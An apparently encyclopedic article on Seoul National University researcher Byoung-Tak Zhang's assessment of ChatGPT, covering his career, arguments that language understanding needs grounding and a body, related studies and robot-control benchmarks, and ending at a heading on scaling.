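# Byoung-Tak Zhang on ChatGPT and the limits of large language models

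## Zhang's background and first assessment of ChatGPT

Byoung-Tak Zhang (장병탁, also romanised Jang Byung-tak) is a computer scientist at Seoul National University (SNU) who has worked on neural networks and robots since the 1990s. He was director of the university's AI Institute when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Korean interviewers asked him for his assessment. He told them that ChatGPT was a real advance because it brought AI to people with no technical training. He also said that it handled words without fully understanding them, and that human-level AI would need a body to sense and act. AI researchers have long disputed how much a machine can learn from text alone, and Zhang took a side in that dispute long before ChatGPT.

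### Career

*한국형 제조특화 로봇이 美·中 패권 뚫을 무기...피지컬 GPT 선도해야* (진, 2026), an interview for the technology site ZDNet Korea, traces Zhang's interest in the field to a paper on neural networks that he came across by chance in his third year at university. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, whose connections change in strength as it learns from data. Few computer scientists took the approach seriously at the time. Zhang went to Germany to study it, and one of his fellow students there was Sebastian Thrun, who later led Google's self-driving car project.

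According to a profile from his research group, the SNU Biointelligence Lab, Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in 1986 and a master's in 1988 at SNU, then a doctorate at the University of Bonn in 1992. From 1992 to 1995 he was a research fellow at the GMD, Germany's national research centre for information technology. He has been a professor of computer science at SNU since 1997, with adjunct posts in cognitive science and brain science. He also spent visiting years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory and Princeton's neuroscience institute. In August 2019 he became director of the new SNU AI Institute. More than 300 faculty members from 62 departments work with the institute as joint researchers, according to SNU People's *Humans and AI Will Live and Evolve Together*, the university interview in which Zhang discussed ChatGPT at greatest length.

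His later posts are closer to industry. In April 2025 South Korea's industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that aims to develop humanoid robots. The Korea Times (2025) put expected investment by 2030 at more than 1 trillion won, about $685 million. At the launch Zhang headed the alliance's AI division, according to Rocking Robots' *South Korea launches the K-Humanoid Alliance*, while Han Jeakweon of Hanyang University headed the hardware side. By June 2026, when 진 interviewed him, Zhang was chair of the whole alliance, director of the university's healthcare AI institute and chief executive of a robotics company he had founded.

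That company spells its English name Tommoro Robotics. Some of the press write "Tomorrow Robotics", as Shin (2026) did in *Tomorrow Robotics and Rainbow Robotics Partner on Physical AI Technology*, which reported a July 2026 agreement to develop humanoid robots with the manufacturer Rainbow Robotics. Tommoro Robotics grew out of Zhang's laboratory and develops robot foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, in this case a robot's actions. So by 2026 Zhang had a commercial interest in the view that AI needs a body, although that view is much older than the company.

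### How a language model learns, and some terms

ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually comes next, its error is −log p, which is about 0.69 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to reduce the error, and repeats this across all the text. To write, the trained model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further on human feedback, which steered the model towards answers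 that people preferred. GPT stands for "Generative Pre-trained Transformer", and a transformer is the type of neural network it uses.

Zhang explained to 진 that programmers used to turn human knowledge into rules for the machine. For such systems, they instead supply data and the right answers, say 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and the network works out the rest. A language model doesn't even need people to label the data, because each next word in the text is already the right answer. Zhang said the approach took off when it did because the internet supplied data, computers became more powerful, and researchers had deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Graphics processors mattered because they carry out in parallel the calculations that an ordinary processor has to do one after another.

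Scaling means pushing on with the same recipe, improving a model by giving it more data, more computing power and more parameters.

Grounding is the connection between a word and the thing, sensation or action it stands for. Someone who knows the word "lemon" can usually connect it with a colour, a sour taste and the feel of the peel. A network trained only on text has processed many sentences about lemons but has never sensed one. One proposed remedy is embodied AI, which has a physical body, perceives through sensors, acts, and learns from the results. In 2026 Zhang also used the industry's term, physical AI, which includes self-driving cars as well as robots. He told 진 that temperature, humidity and camera readings from a factory are also physical data, and that most of what the human senses take in has not yet been turned into data.

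Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, though definitions vary and many leave out manual work. Zhang prefers the term human-level AI, meaning AI that perceives, understands and acts in the real world as people do. SNU People gives the example of a machine that can tell a banana from the other fruit on a table and bring it to him. A system that passed every written exam could meet some definitions of AGI and still be unable to do this, so evidence of progress towards one goal is not necessarily evidence of progress towards the other.

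### Perception research before ChatGPT

The SNU Biointelligence Lab begins its account of its research by asking how the brain builds a model of the world that lets it act immediately and reliably. Its researchers have recorded people's daily activity over long periods with smart glasses, watches and body sensors to build what they call "robotic surrogates" of an embodied mind. They have also used films and television dramas to study how the brain forms memories of events from a long and crowded sequence. Their stated aim is a computational model of the brain that develops into human-level machine intelligence through a lifetime of interaction with its surroundings.

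Zhang's lectures covered similar themes. His laboratory's selection of his talks runs from 2007 to November 2019 and includes "Cloning Humans to Build Personal AI Robots" (Tokyo, 2016), "AI 3.0: From Virtual to Real" (2018), "Teaching Robots to See, Hear, Talk & Act Like Humans Using Videos" (2018) and "Video Turing Test: A Challenge for Human-Level AI" (February 2019). In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether its written conversation could pass for a person's; Zhang's title replaces text with video. The list gives only titles and dates, so it shows what occupied Zhang in those years but not how he argued for it.

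As part of this work, Zhang and members of his laboratory published *DramaQA* (2020), which tests whether AI systems can watch clips from a Korean television drama, *Another Miss Oh*, and answer questions about the story. The dataset has 17,983 pairs of questions and answers, drawn from 23,928 clips of varying length. The researchers sorted the pairs into four levels of difficulty based on the stages of human cognitive development, so that the results would indicate roughly how advanced a system's understanding was as well as how often it was right. They also annotated the characters in the video, because viewers follow a story largely by following the people in it. With the dataset, they released a model that used these annotations to answer the questions.

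*DramaQA* is good evidence that Zhang's group was working on understanding beyond text more than two years before ChatGPT came out. It is weaker evidence of work on embodiment, because a system taking the test only watches recorded scenes from a single series and cannot act to change what happens next. The interest in action is evident in the robot lectures and the laboratory's stated aims. Zhang later discusses perception and action together, but they are separate requirements, since a machine could perceive without being able to act.

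### The interviews

Most of what Zhang said about ChatGPT itself comes from the undated SNU People interview. It probably took place in the spring of 2023 or later. The introduction to the same issue, *Coexistence with AI*, mentions AI that "smoothly passes the bar exam", a result OpenAI announced for GPT-4 in March 2023. The issue's contents page also names Hong Lim Ryu, who took office in February 2023, as the university's president. The interview's English is uneven, so the general meaning of Zhang's answers is more reliable than any single phrase.

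Zhang gave interviews to the newspaper Asia Economy both before and after ChatGPT's release. In June 2020 he discussed work and automation for Lee's article *Do Not Fear the AI Era*. On 20 June 2023 he discussed education in a telephone interview for *An Era of Learning AI Textbooks Like Korean, English, and Math*. His ZDNet Korea interview of 15 June 2026 covers the history of AI, physical AI and industrial policy. It is the best source for his present views, but a poor one for his first reaction to ChatGPT because it came more than three years after the release.

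### What impressed Zhang

Zhang began his answer to SNU People with AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game go in Seoul in 2016. The match drew enormous attention in South Korea, but Zhang said people saw AlphaGo as something for experts, to be watched rather than used. "Language is open to use by anyone, isn't it?" he said of ChatGPT. He said the technology had become directly useful in daily life and work, and people had become familiar with it by using it. He remarked with a laugh that "GPT" is jargon, yet everyone had already got used to it.

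ChatGPT gained a million users within five days, which supports this part of the argument. But the comparison is about how the public encountered the two systems, not how they learned. The interview later presents AlphaGo as an example of "AI that experiences", a system that improved through experience instead of relying on knowledge that people had put in. AlphaGo could learn from the consequences of its moves, while ChatGPT learned mainly from text that others had written. By Zhang's own standard that machines should learn by acting, AlphaGo was the more promising design in that one respect, although it could act only on a go board of 361 points.

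Zhang was also impressed by the quality of ChatGPT's writing. He said that earlier chatbots had all failed, and that ChatGPT differed in its size and the quantity of literature it had learned from, which together allowed it to compose a long text. He was crediting scale, although his own research programme lay elsewhere. He complained that ChatGPT did not grasp context, but he did not dismiss its fluency as a trick, and he granted that machines had reached the point of reading "certain texts" and composing new ones.

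### Living and evolving together

Zhang expected people and AI to change together, which the interview calls co-evolution. He thought those who shut AI out would fall behind, while sensible people would use it as a tool and move on to higher-value work. SNU People prints this passage with a closing quotation mark but no opening one, so it is not quite clear where Zhang's own words begin. The argument draws on the history of games. Early researchers predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within 10 to 20 years, but it took 47. Programs mastered go, a harder game, much faster once they could learn for themselves. The passage concludes that people and AI will evolve side by side because the evolution of AI will not be easy to speed up.

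The inference holds only if AI improves slowly enough for people to adapt at each step, and the example of go hardly supports that. Zhang's later remarks support it even less. In 2026 he told 진 that AI had advanced far more in the past ten years than in the sixty before, and agreed when the reporter likened the change to a quantum jump. The practical advice doesn't depend on slow improvement, because learning to use AI makes at least as much sense if it improves quickly. But Zhang gave no mechanism or timetable for his expectation that people and AI would adapt as partners at a similar pace.

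Zhang was already optimistic about AI in 2020, when Lee's interview with him ran under a headline about AI replacing some jobs and creating new occupations. In June 2023 he told Asia Economy that rote learning would no longer work in the era ChatGPT had opened, and that AI might become a basic subject like Korean or mathematics. The government's planned AI textbooks only matched exercises to a pupil's level, but he wanted pupils to use AI as a tool in every subject. He also wanted the education ministry to address the shortage of AI specialists, since enrolment limits kept universities from admitting more computer science students.

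Zhang did not want this education to be purely technical. He told the paper that AI research had originally set out to make "machines like humans" and so required the humanities and social sciences as well as mathematics. He told SNU People that a two-hour meeting with a philosophy professor had sometimes settled a question he had been working on for years.

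## Whether understanding language requires a body

Zhang told SNU People that ChatGPT "speaks only words" because it learned from text, and that it was hard to say whether it had completely understood language. To tell a cup from a bucket, he argued, a machine has to distinguish them by sight as well as in words, so it needs training on images. But sorting images is only classification. Proper understanding takes a level of cognition that combines many kinds of experience, including sound, and Zhang considered this impossible at the time. He concluded that AI needs a physical body so that it can learn for itself through sensors and then perceive and act.

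The interview's examples are things people do without much thought. AI could solve problems from the College Scholastic Ability Test, Korea's university entrance exam, but had difficulty brewing coffee or cleaning a room. Zhang said it could not tell at a glance whether his conversation was an interview, a seminar or a discussion, because its vision was still at an elementary level. Another example is fetching the banana, the task he had in mind for his own robot. The interview quotes Zhang directly on the seminar and the cups, but paraphrases him on the coffee and the banana.

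These examples require different abilities. Telling an interview from a seminar takes sight and perhaps hearing, while fetching a banana takes both, as well as hands. The last step of the argument also has a gap, since a fixed camera and microphone supply sight and sound without a body that moves. Zhang may have meant the kind of experience that comes only from acting. He described robots that "act and learn in the real world" and contrasted human-level AI with "virtual-world AI", but he gives no reason in the interview why a simulated world would not be enough.

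The South Korean government has funded research based on this reasoning. RnDCircle's *장병탁 연구실*, a listing of the work of Zhang's laboratory, includes a project running from August 2023 to August 2032. Its stated aim is to overcome the fundamental limits of generative AI, represented by ChatGPT, by developing AI that has a body, communicates with people, and understands and acts in the real world. It also aims to make the institute one of the world's three main centres for embodied AI. The listed funding is 808.5 million won (roughly $550,000), which is modest if it covers all nine years. A related project, from 2024 to 2028, aims to produce a large foundation model for actions that keeps improving itself in the real world.

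### Three claims in one argument

Zhang treats three claims as one: that words need links to perception, that perception needs action, and that action needs a physical body. Any of them could be true even if the next were false.

If words need links to perception, a model trained only on text should know less about how things look, sound and feel than about whether they are pleasant or important. Training it on images too should narrow the gap. If perception needs action, a system that has only watched should misjudge what objects can be used for, and one that acts and sees the results should do better. If action needs a physical body, neither practice in simulation nor general knowledge from text and pictures should carry over well to real robots.

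Psychologists also distinguish grounding from embodiment. According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, research on grounded cognition does not assume that only the body can ground a concept. Regularities in the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity, may also shape concepts.

An early test of GPT-3, a text-only predecessor of ChatGPT, seemed to support all three claims. *It takes a body to understand the world*, published in The Conversation, described questions put to the model about what objects can be used for. GPT-3 chose a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, and a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt. The article attributed these mistakes to the lack of a body. But GPT-3 had neither seen nor handled a thermos, so its mistakes could not show which kind of experience was missing. They also could not show whether a better model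 trained on similar text would have made the same mistakes.

### Grounding through the senses and through words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who set out the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990, makes a more developed case that words cannot get their meaning from other words alone. *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025), written as a dialogue with GPT-4, distinguishes two ways of learning what a word refers to. Direct grounding means learning to recognise things and deal with them through the senses, by trial and error. Indirect grounding means learning from a description. "An apple is a round, red fruit" is useful to someone who already knows what "round", "red" and "fruit" refer to. If that person had learned those words from definitions too, they would first have needed to know the words in those definitions, and so on. Harnad concludes that grounding "cannot be indirect all the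 way down".

Harnad and his co-workers have estimated how many words a person would need to know to learn the rest from a dictionary. They treat the dictionary as a network in which an arrow runs from each word used in a definition to the word it defines. Some arrows form circles, as when "big" and "large" are used to define each other. They look for the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every circle, which mathematicians call a minimum feedback vertex set. Someone who knew those words could learn all the others from definitions. For real dictionaries, the set contains about 1,000 words. Many different sets of that size would work, and all of them lie within a core of about a tenth of the dictionary.

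According to Harnad, ChatGPT has not grounded even those 1,000 words. Its definitions can ground new words for human readers, who have the necessary experience, but they lead the model only to more words. The small number also supports Zhang's opponents, because if 1,000 grounded words are enough to define the rest, a machine might need far less bodily experience than a human gets in a lifetime, and pictures could ground many of the 1,000.

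Harnad would not accept pictures as enough. He thinks people learn a category by doing the right thing with its members and correcting their mistakes, and his preferred test of a machine covers what it does in the world as well as what it writes. But in his account, the right thing can be eating something or simply naming it, and a network that learns from its errors can already name objects in photographs. Harnad told GPT-4 that none of its words were grounded, although its training had included images. His verdict therefore assumes that training on images provided no grounding at all.

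Others argue that a body may not be necessary, because text carries information about the physical world. People wrote it about a world they could see and touch, so the patterns in which words occur together partly follow patterns in that world. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that researchers have recovered some of the structure of human colour perception from text alone. People born blind also lack direct experience of colour, and *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which blind people understood and responded to the concept of colour much as sighted people did. Some philosophers identify a word's meaning with its role in reasoning, that is, what follows from it and what it rules out. On that view, a model could have meanings without any contact with the things its words refer to, though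 this is easier to accept for abstract terms such as "prime number" than for words for physical objects such as "lemon".

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues more cautiously that a lack of grounding cannot disqualify a language model in advance, because informed people disagree about how much grounding matters even to meaning in human minds. The useful test is whether a model's concepts differ measurably from those of a grounded system. If they do not, there is little reason to insist on grounding. This argument does not establish that language models understand, but it makes the question one that experiments can address. Zhang's opponents also do not have to rely on text alone, since a machine without a physical body can learn from images, recordings and simulated worlds, which can supply much of what text leaves out.

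### How models rate words

The most direct measurement is in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), which compared language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one from 829 people and one from 3,500. People had rated, among other things, how pleasant each word was, how easy it was to imagine, and how strongly they experienced what it referred to through each of six senses and through movements of five parts of the body. The models agreed with people most on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory features and least on movement. Models that had learned from images came closer to people on visual features.

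The 2023 preprint of this work includes figures for GPT-3.5, which had learned from text, and GPT-4, which had learned from text and images. Each model rated the words four times, under instructions matched to those the human raters had received. Xu and colleagues averaged each model's ratings and calculated their rank correlations with the human averages. A correlation of 1 means the model and the people put the words in the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

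| What people and models rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How strongly people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How strongly people experience it with foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 improved most on the features that human ratings tie most closely to sight, with a correlation of 0.77 between improvement and closeness to sight across the 18 features. This is what one would expect if words need links to perception, and it also suggests that pictures can supply many of those links. Although GPT-4 had never touched or tasted anything, it agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another on touch and taste, as well as on sight, sensations inside the body, and movements of the hand and arm.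 It did worse on smell, other kinds of movement, and hearing, which is Zhang's example of what image training leaves out.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of images, because OpenAI had disclosed little about how the two models differed, and GPT-4 may have improved for other reasons. A more basic problem is that the task tests whether a model can predict how people experience a flower, not whether it could recognise one or pick one up. Some of the gap also seems to close without any new sensory input. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance on this kind of task.

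Newer models still differ from people in how they ground abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* repeated two psychology experiments on 21 models, asking them to list properties of such concepts, and found that the difference was large and consistent. The researchers also found features related to the senses, internal states and social life inside Google's Gemma models. The models may therefore hold some of this information without using it as people do.

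These studies are fairly good evidence for the link between words and perception. They are much weaker evidence about bodies, since a model trained only on text and pictures lacks hearing, smell and action all at once. Some neuroscientists still agree with Zhang on the larger point. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports that a team led from the University of Southern California argues the next generation of AI needs a sense of embodiment to reason better and more safely.

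### Language models in control of robots

Robots allow a harder test of the claims about action and the body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten household and light industrial tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test attempts, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

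GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, and in 21 of 60 attempts at the other tasks. Even so, no one would have expected this result from GPT-3's mistakes about stones and hairpins. But the models that achieved it are no longer the kind Zhang criticised. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that people still call such systems language models, although they now work with more than language. Their success supports his view that words should be joined to sight, but it counts against the view that a system must grow up in a body before it can use one.

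Feedback from action does help. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated contest in which four leading language models beat specialised robot programs at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to the best of those programs at opening doors, pouring and similar work. When the testers stopped telling a model how far its movements had missed, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and its average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. In another test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. It lifted the pot properly with both hands after a written hint to use the handles, so it had failed to apply knowledge that was available in words.

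Language models also rely on skills that other systems have learned. Anthropic found that they mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. So the body may matter for movement even where it matters little for language.

Much of that training takes place in simulation. Figure AI trained its Helix 02 humanoid in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. Other developers rely on demonstrations. The roboticist Benjie Holson, interviewed for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, had expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using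 only cameras, by adding more demonstrations. Those demonstrations involve a body, since a person has to steer a robot through the task hundreds of times. But the new system learns from the recordings rather than teaching itself through its own sensors, as Zhang envisions.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has taken such methods into factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the laboratory's most capable model for turning images and instructions into robot movements. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One model tracked the job while another moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google did not disclose the number of attempts, their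 length or the speed of the line. The trial shows that a robot can do one useful job in a real factory, but a 4% error rate could still be too high for a production line, and sorting brackets requires little of the general understanding Zhang was after.

Robot control has improved quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by November 2026 language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. But most tasks on real robots remained unsolved, and the robots were slow.

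### Zhang's examples in late 2026

Zhang conceded that training on images would let models tell cups from buckets, and current models can. Handling a cup is harder. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in Google's tests, Gemini Robotics 2.5 took down a hanging cup and put it on a table 75% of the time, up from 29% for the earlier system.

Zhang's description of machine vision as elementary is also out of date. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy for a model that finds the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. Distinguishing an interview from a seminar is a different skill, closer to answering the story questions in Zhang's *DramaQA*. But it requires only watching and listening, so better perception would correct a model's mistakes, and a body would add little.

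A language model can get a robot to pick the right object, at least on a prepared table. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When the model worked from what it saw, it picked the right object in 90% of attempts at the harder of two tests, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. Each of the model's attempts with this method cost about $5. When it had to choose ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at the easier test. The two set-ups differed in more than vision, but the contrast is roughly what Zhang would have predicted.

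Robots can do much of the job of making coffee, but not yet as reliably as people expect of one another. One of Artificial Analysis' ten tasks covers only one step in brewing a cup. The robot must pour water from a kettle through a dripper, with at least 150 millilitres passing through and no more than 5% spilled. For making coffee with a machine, Wizwand's *AC-One*, a list of benchmark results, gives a best score of 62 on a measure of partial success.

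Zhang's remark about cleaning has held up best. Gemini Robotics 2.5 swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% of attempts, while its predecessor never succeeded. Figure AI has shown its humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions without help, but The Decoder notes that the company gave no error rates. In simulated tests by Artificial Analysis, the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

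## Whether larger models lead to human-level AI

Zhang's complaints about coffee and cleaning could describe the state of AI at the time or a limit of its method. If he meant only the former, larger models trained on more data might reach human-level AI. His account of AI's history partly answers the question, since it credits much of the progress to sheer quantity.

### Seventy years of AI

Zhang told 진 that AI turned 70 in 2026, counting from the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. He dated its turning point both to around 2012 and to about the time of AlphaGo, which didn't play Lee Sedol until 2016. The usual date is 2012, because a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin that year. He added that, in a sense, the first people to lose their jobs to AI were the AI researchers who stayed with the old methods.

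Two of the three causes Zhang gives for the take-off, data and computing power, are quantities. The third, deep learning, developed an old idea. In *The Brain That Wouldn’t Die*, a lecture to a Korean symposium on brain engineering, Zhang (2021) traced it to a 1943 mathematical model of the nerve cell. The idea had to wait about seventy years for enough data and fast enough machines, an account that a believer in scaling would largely share.

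Zhang disagrees with the scaling view because of what the data contain. He told 진 that generative AI has learned from material that was already digital, mainly text and at best still images, and ignores what the other senses take in. This description of the leading models was out of date by June 2026, when several could work with video or sound, but it was still fair for touch, force and temperature.

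### The "physical GPT"

In the same interview, Zhang said that after building giant language models, American companies were now trying to build a foundation model for the physical world, "so to speak, a 'physical GPT'". Building one means pooling all the available physical data and training on it, which takes enormous capital. He mentioned a company started at Stanford with about 13 students that raised 600 billion won, around $410 million, in its first investment round. Tommoro Robotics calls its own models Habilis and planned a commercial version for 2026.

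진 (2026) explains in *전문가 6인이 쓴 K-피지컬 AI 성적표…"정책 방향은 'A', 실행은 빠르게"* that one such model should be able to run many different robots. In the simplest version, it learns much as a language model does. A person steers a robot through a task while the system records what the cameras show (o), the instruction (l) and each movement (a). The model assigns a probability to every movement it could make next, and its error is −log p(a | o, l), the same measure used for predicting the next word in a text. Training reduces that error across all the recordings.

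Copying movements is less forgiving of mistakes than this suggests. If a robot gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish the job only about 60% of the time (0.99^50). In practice, one mistake also makes the next more likely, because an arm that has drifted a centimetre off course may be in a position that the demonstrations don't cover. More demonstrations help, especially of recoveries. So does letting the robot practise and correct itself, which is closer to what Zhang means by learning.

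The other difficulty is where the recordings come from. Zhang told a forum in September 2026 that the bottleneck was "good action data" more than the model (박, 2026, *장병탁 교수 "피지컬 AI는 이제 시작…데이터 팩토리 더 투자해야"*). He added that a "data flywheel" opens up performance gaps between robots. The term usually describes a loop in which working robots produce data that improve the model, which lets developers put more robots to work. At the same forum, Kim Min-pyo, chief executive of Doosan Robotics, went further than Zhang and called physical AI a separate problem from language models. He compared the internet's store of text to a fossil fuel. On this view, robot developers have to make their data because they cannot find it. Kim also warned that data from simulators do not fully match the real world.

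### What Zhang objects to

These scattered remarks suggest that Zhang objects to the kind of data language models learn from, not to scaling itself, though he has not set out this position. The inference has a fair amount of support. He credited ChatGPT's success to its size, he thinks a physical GPT needs all the data anyone can pool, and he considers data a bigger obstacle than model design. His laboratory's project on robot actions also has "ultra-large" in its title.

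The inference fits Zhang's 2026 remarks on industry better than his research programme. In the 2021 lecture, he divided AI into three generations: the first ran on rules and knowledge, the second learned from data, and the third, still to come, would learn by doing and from feedback. A physical GPT that learned from recordings of other people's movements and then stopped learning would have the right kind of data but still belong to the second generation. Zhang therefore seems to have another objection, that such a system does not gather its own experience, and more recordings would not resolve it.

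### Learning after training

Once developers finish training a standard language model, its parameters stay fixed. It can use whatever a user puts into the conversation, but a new conversation starts from the same parameters. Continual learning means changing them afterwards without losing what the model learned before. Zhang's aim of an AI that "learns by itself through sensors" seems to require it, and the 2021 lecture places it on the way to human-level AI, in a scheme of six levels:

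| Level | What happens at this level | Zhang's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People program the machine | Tool |
| 2 | The AI writes its own algorithms | Oracle |
| 3 | The AI produces its own training data and learns continually | Genie |
| 4 | The AI changes its own objective function and improves itself repeatedly | Sovereign |
| 5 | The AI adjusts its own purpose and mission | AGI, or human-level AI |
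| 6 | The AI outperforms people at level 5 | Superintelligence |

The "objective function" at level 4 is the quantity that training optimizes, such as the error in predicting the next word. Language models already meet part of level 3, because Zhang lists self-supervised learning there and predicting the next word of unlabelled text is a standard example.

Continual learning is hard because a network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters. If it trains only on a new task, each adjustment can move a parameter away from the value that an old task needed, and performance on the old task may collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to keep mixing in old data. Another, elastic weight consolidation, adds the penalty (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the error on the new task. Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, θᵢ is its current value,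 Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depended on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. Parameters that mattered little to the old task are free to change. However, a large λ makes new tasks harder to learn, and over a long series of tasks fewer and fewer parameters remain free.

The laboratory's 2024 to 2028 project on a self-improving action model, called SPARC, belongs to this area. According to RnDCircle, the model is meant to solve everyday problems in real time as it learns. The 2021 lecture had already listed "real-world", "real-life" and "real-time" as demands on AI. The project's listed funding is about 293 million won (roughly $200,000), which could pay for work on the learning method but is far too little to train the kind of physical GPT that Zhang attributes to the Americans.

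*Visual Hindsight Self-Imitation Learning for Interactive Navigation* (2024), a paper from the laboratory, shows what such a method might look like. It concerns agents that must follow an instruction to reach a particular object. Early in training they almost never succeed, so they have few good examples to learn from. Other methods address this with carefully designed rewards or costly expert demonstrations. The laboratory's method takes a failed attempt and treats whatever the agent did reach as the goal, which turns the attempt into a successful example. It represents goals by what the agent saw on reaching them, whereas earlier work used words. The agent learned more from fewer attempts than it did with existing methods. It learns from its own actions, as Zhang wants, but it does so during training, and the method does not address the problem of forgetting.

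The most visible progress in 2026 has come instead from models that learn during a task without changing their parameters. In the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, for instance, models carried lessons from practice forward as notes and code. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments, gives players no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard set-up, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

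This weakens the case that a machine must change its parameters to learn something new by acting. But the environments are virtual, and it is easier to write good notes about the rules of a game than about how hard to squeeze a wet sponge. The notes must also fit within what the model can read at one time. That could become a serious limit for a robot that works in the same house for years, or better note-keeping could make it a minor one.

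### Reasoning and AGI

Zhang has said little about whether language models can reason. In the 2021 lecture, he used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). He matched System 2 to old rule-based programs and System 1 to neural networks, and added a "System 3", tied to action, for future AI. According to one slide, human intelligence involves a sequence of actions towards a long-term goal in an uncertain world, and is more than "a single perception-to-action mapping".

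That division has not lasted. Neural networks now do the slow, deliberate kind of thinking too, and far better than the rule-based programs did. The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, achieved with AI in November 2026. Mathematicians had failed since 1859 to prove this conjecture, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. It is now hard to argue that such systems only play with words, at least in mathematics. But these results do not contradict Zhang's forecasts. In 2020 he told Lee that it was only a matter of time before AI surpassed people in specific fields, such as reading medical images, but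 that physical work, such as cleaning toilets, would take considerably longer because it also needed new hardware. So far he has been right about the order.

Zhang says little about AGI itself beyond a table of levels, which equates AGI with human-level AI and places it after continual learning and self-improvement. AI has not developed in that order. As of 2026, it has solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians, although standard models still do not learn continually. Either the lower levels are not needed for intellectual work, or, as Zhang could reply, level 5 is not about proving theorems.

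Zhang also does not seem to have said when he expects AGI. The lecture includes a chart of stages up to superhuman AI, adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Wood, with a time axis that runs to 2050. The chart is better evidence that he took the possibility seriously than that he had a date in mind. Others in Korea spoke more openly about AGI. Money Today's *AI resembling the number one in all fields is coming* (2026) reported that the science ministry discussed preparations for an "AGI era" in August 2026, while Zhang's lecture on 7 September was about humanoids and their data.

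### The case for scaling

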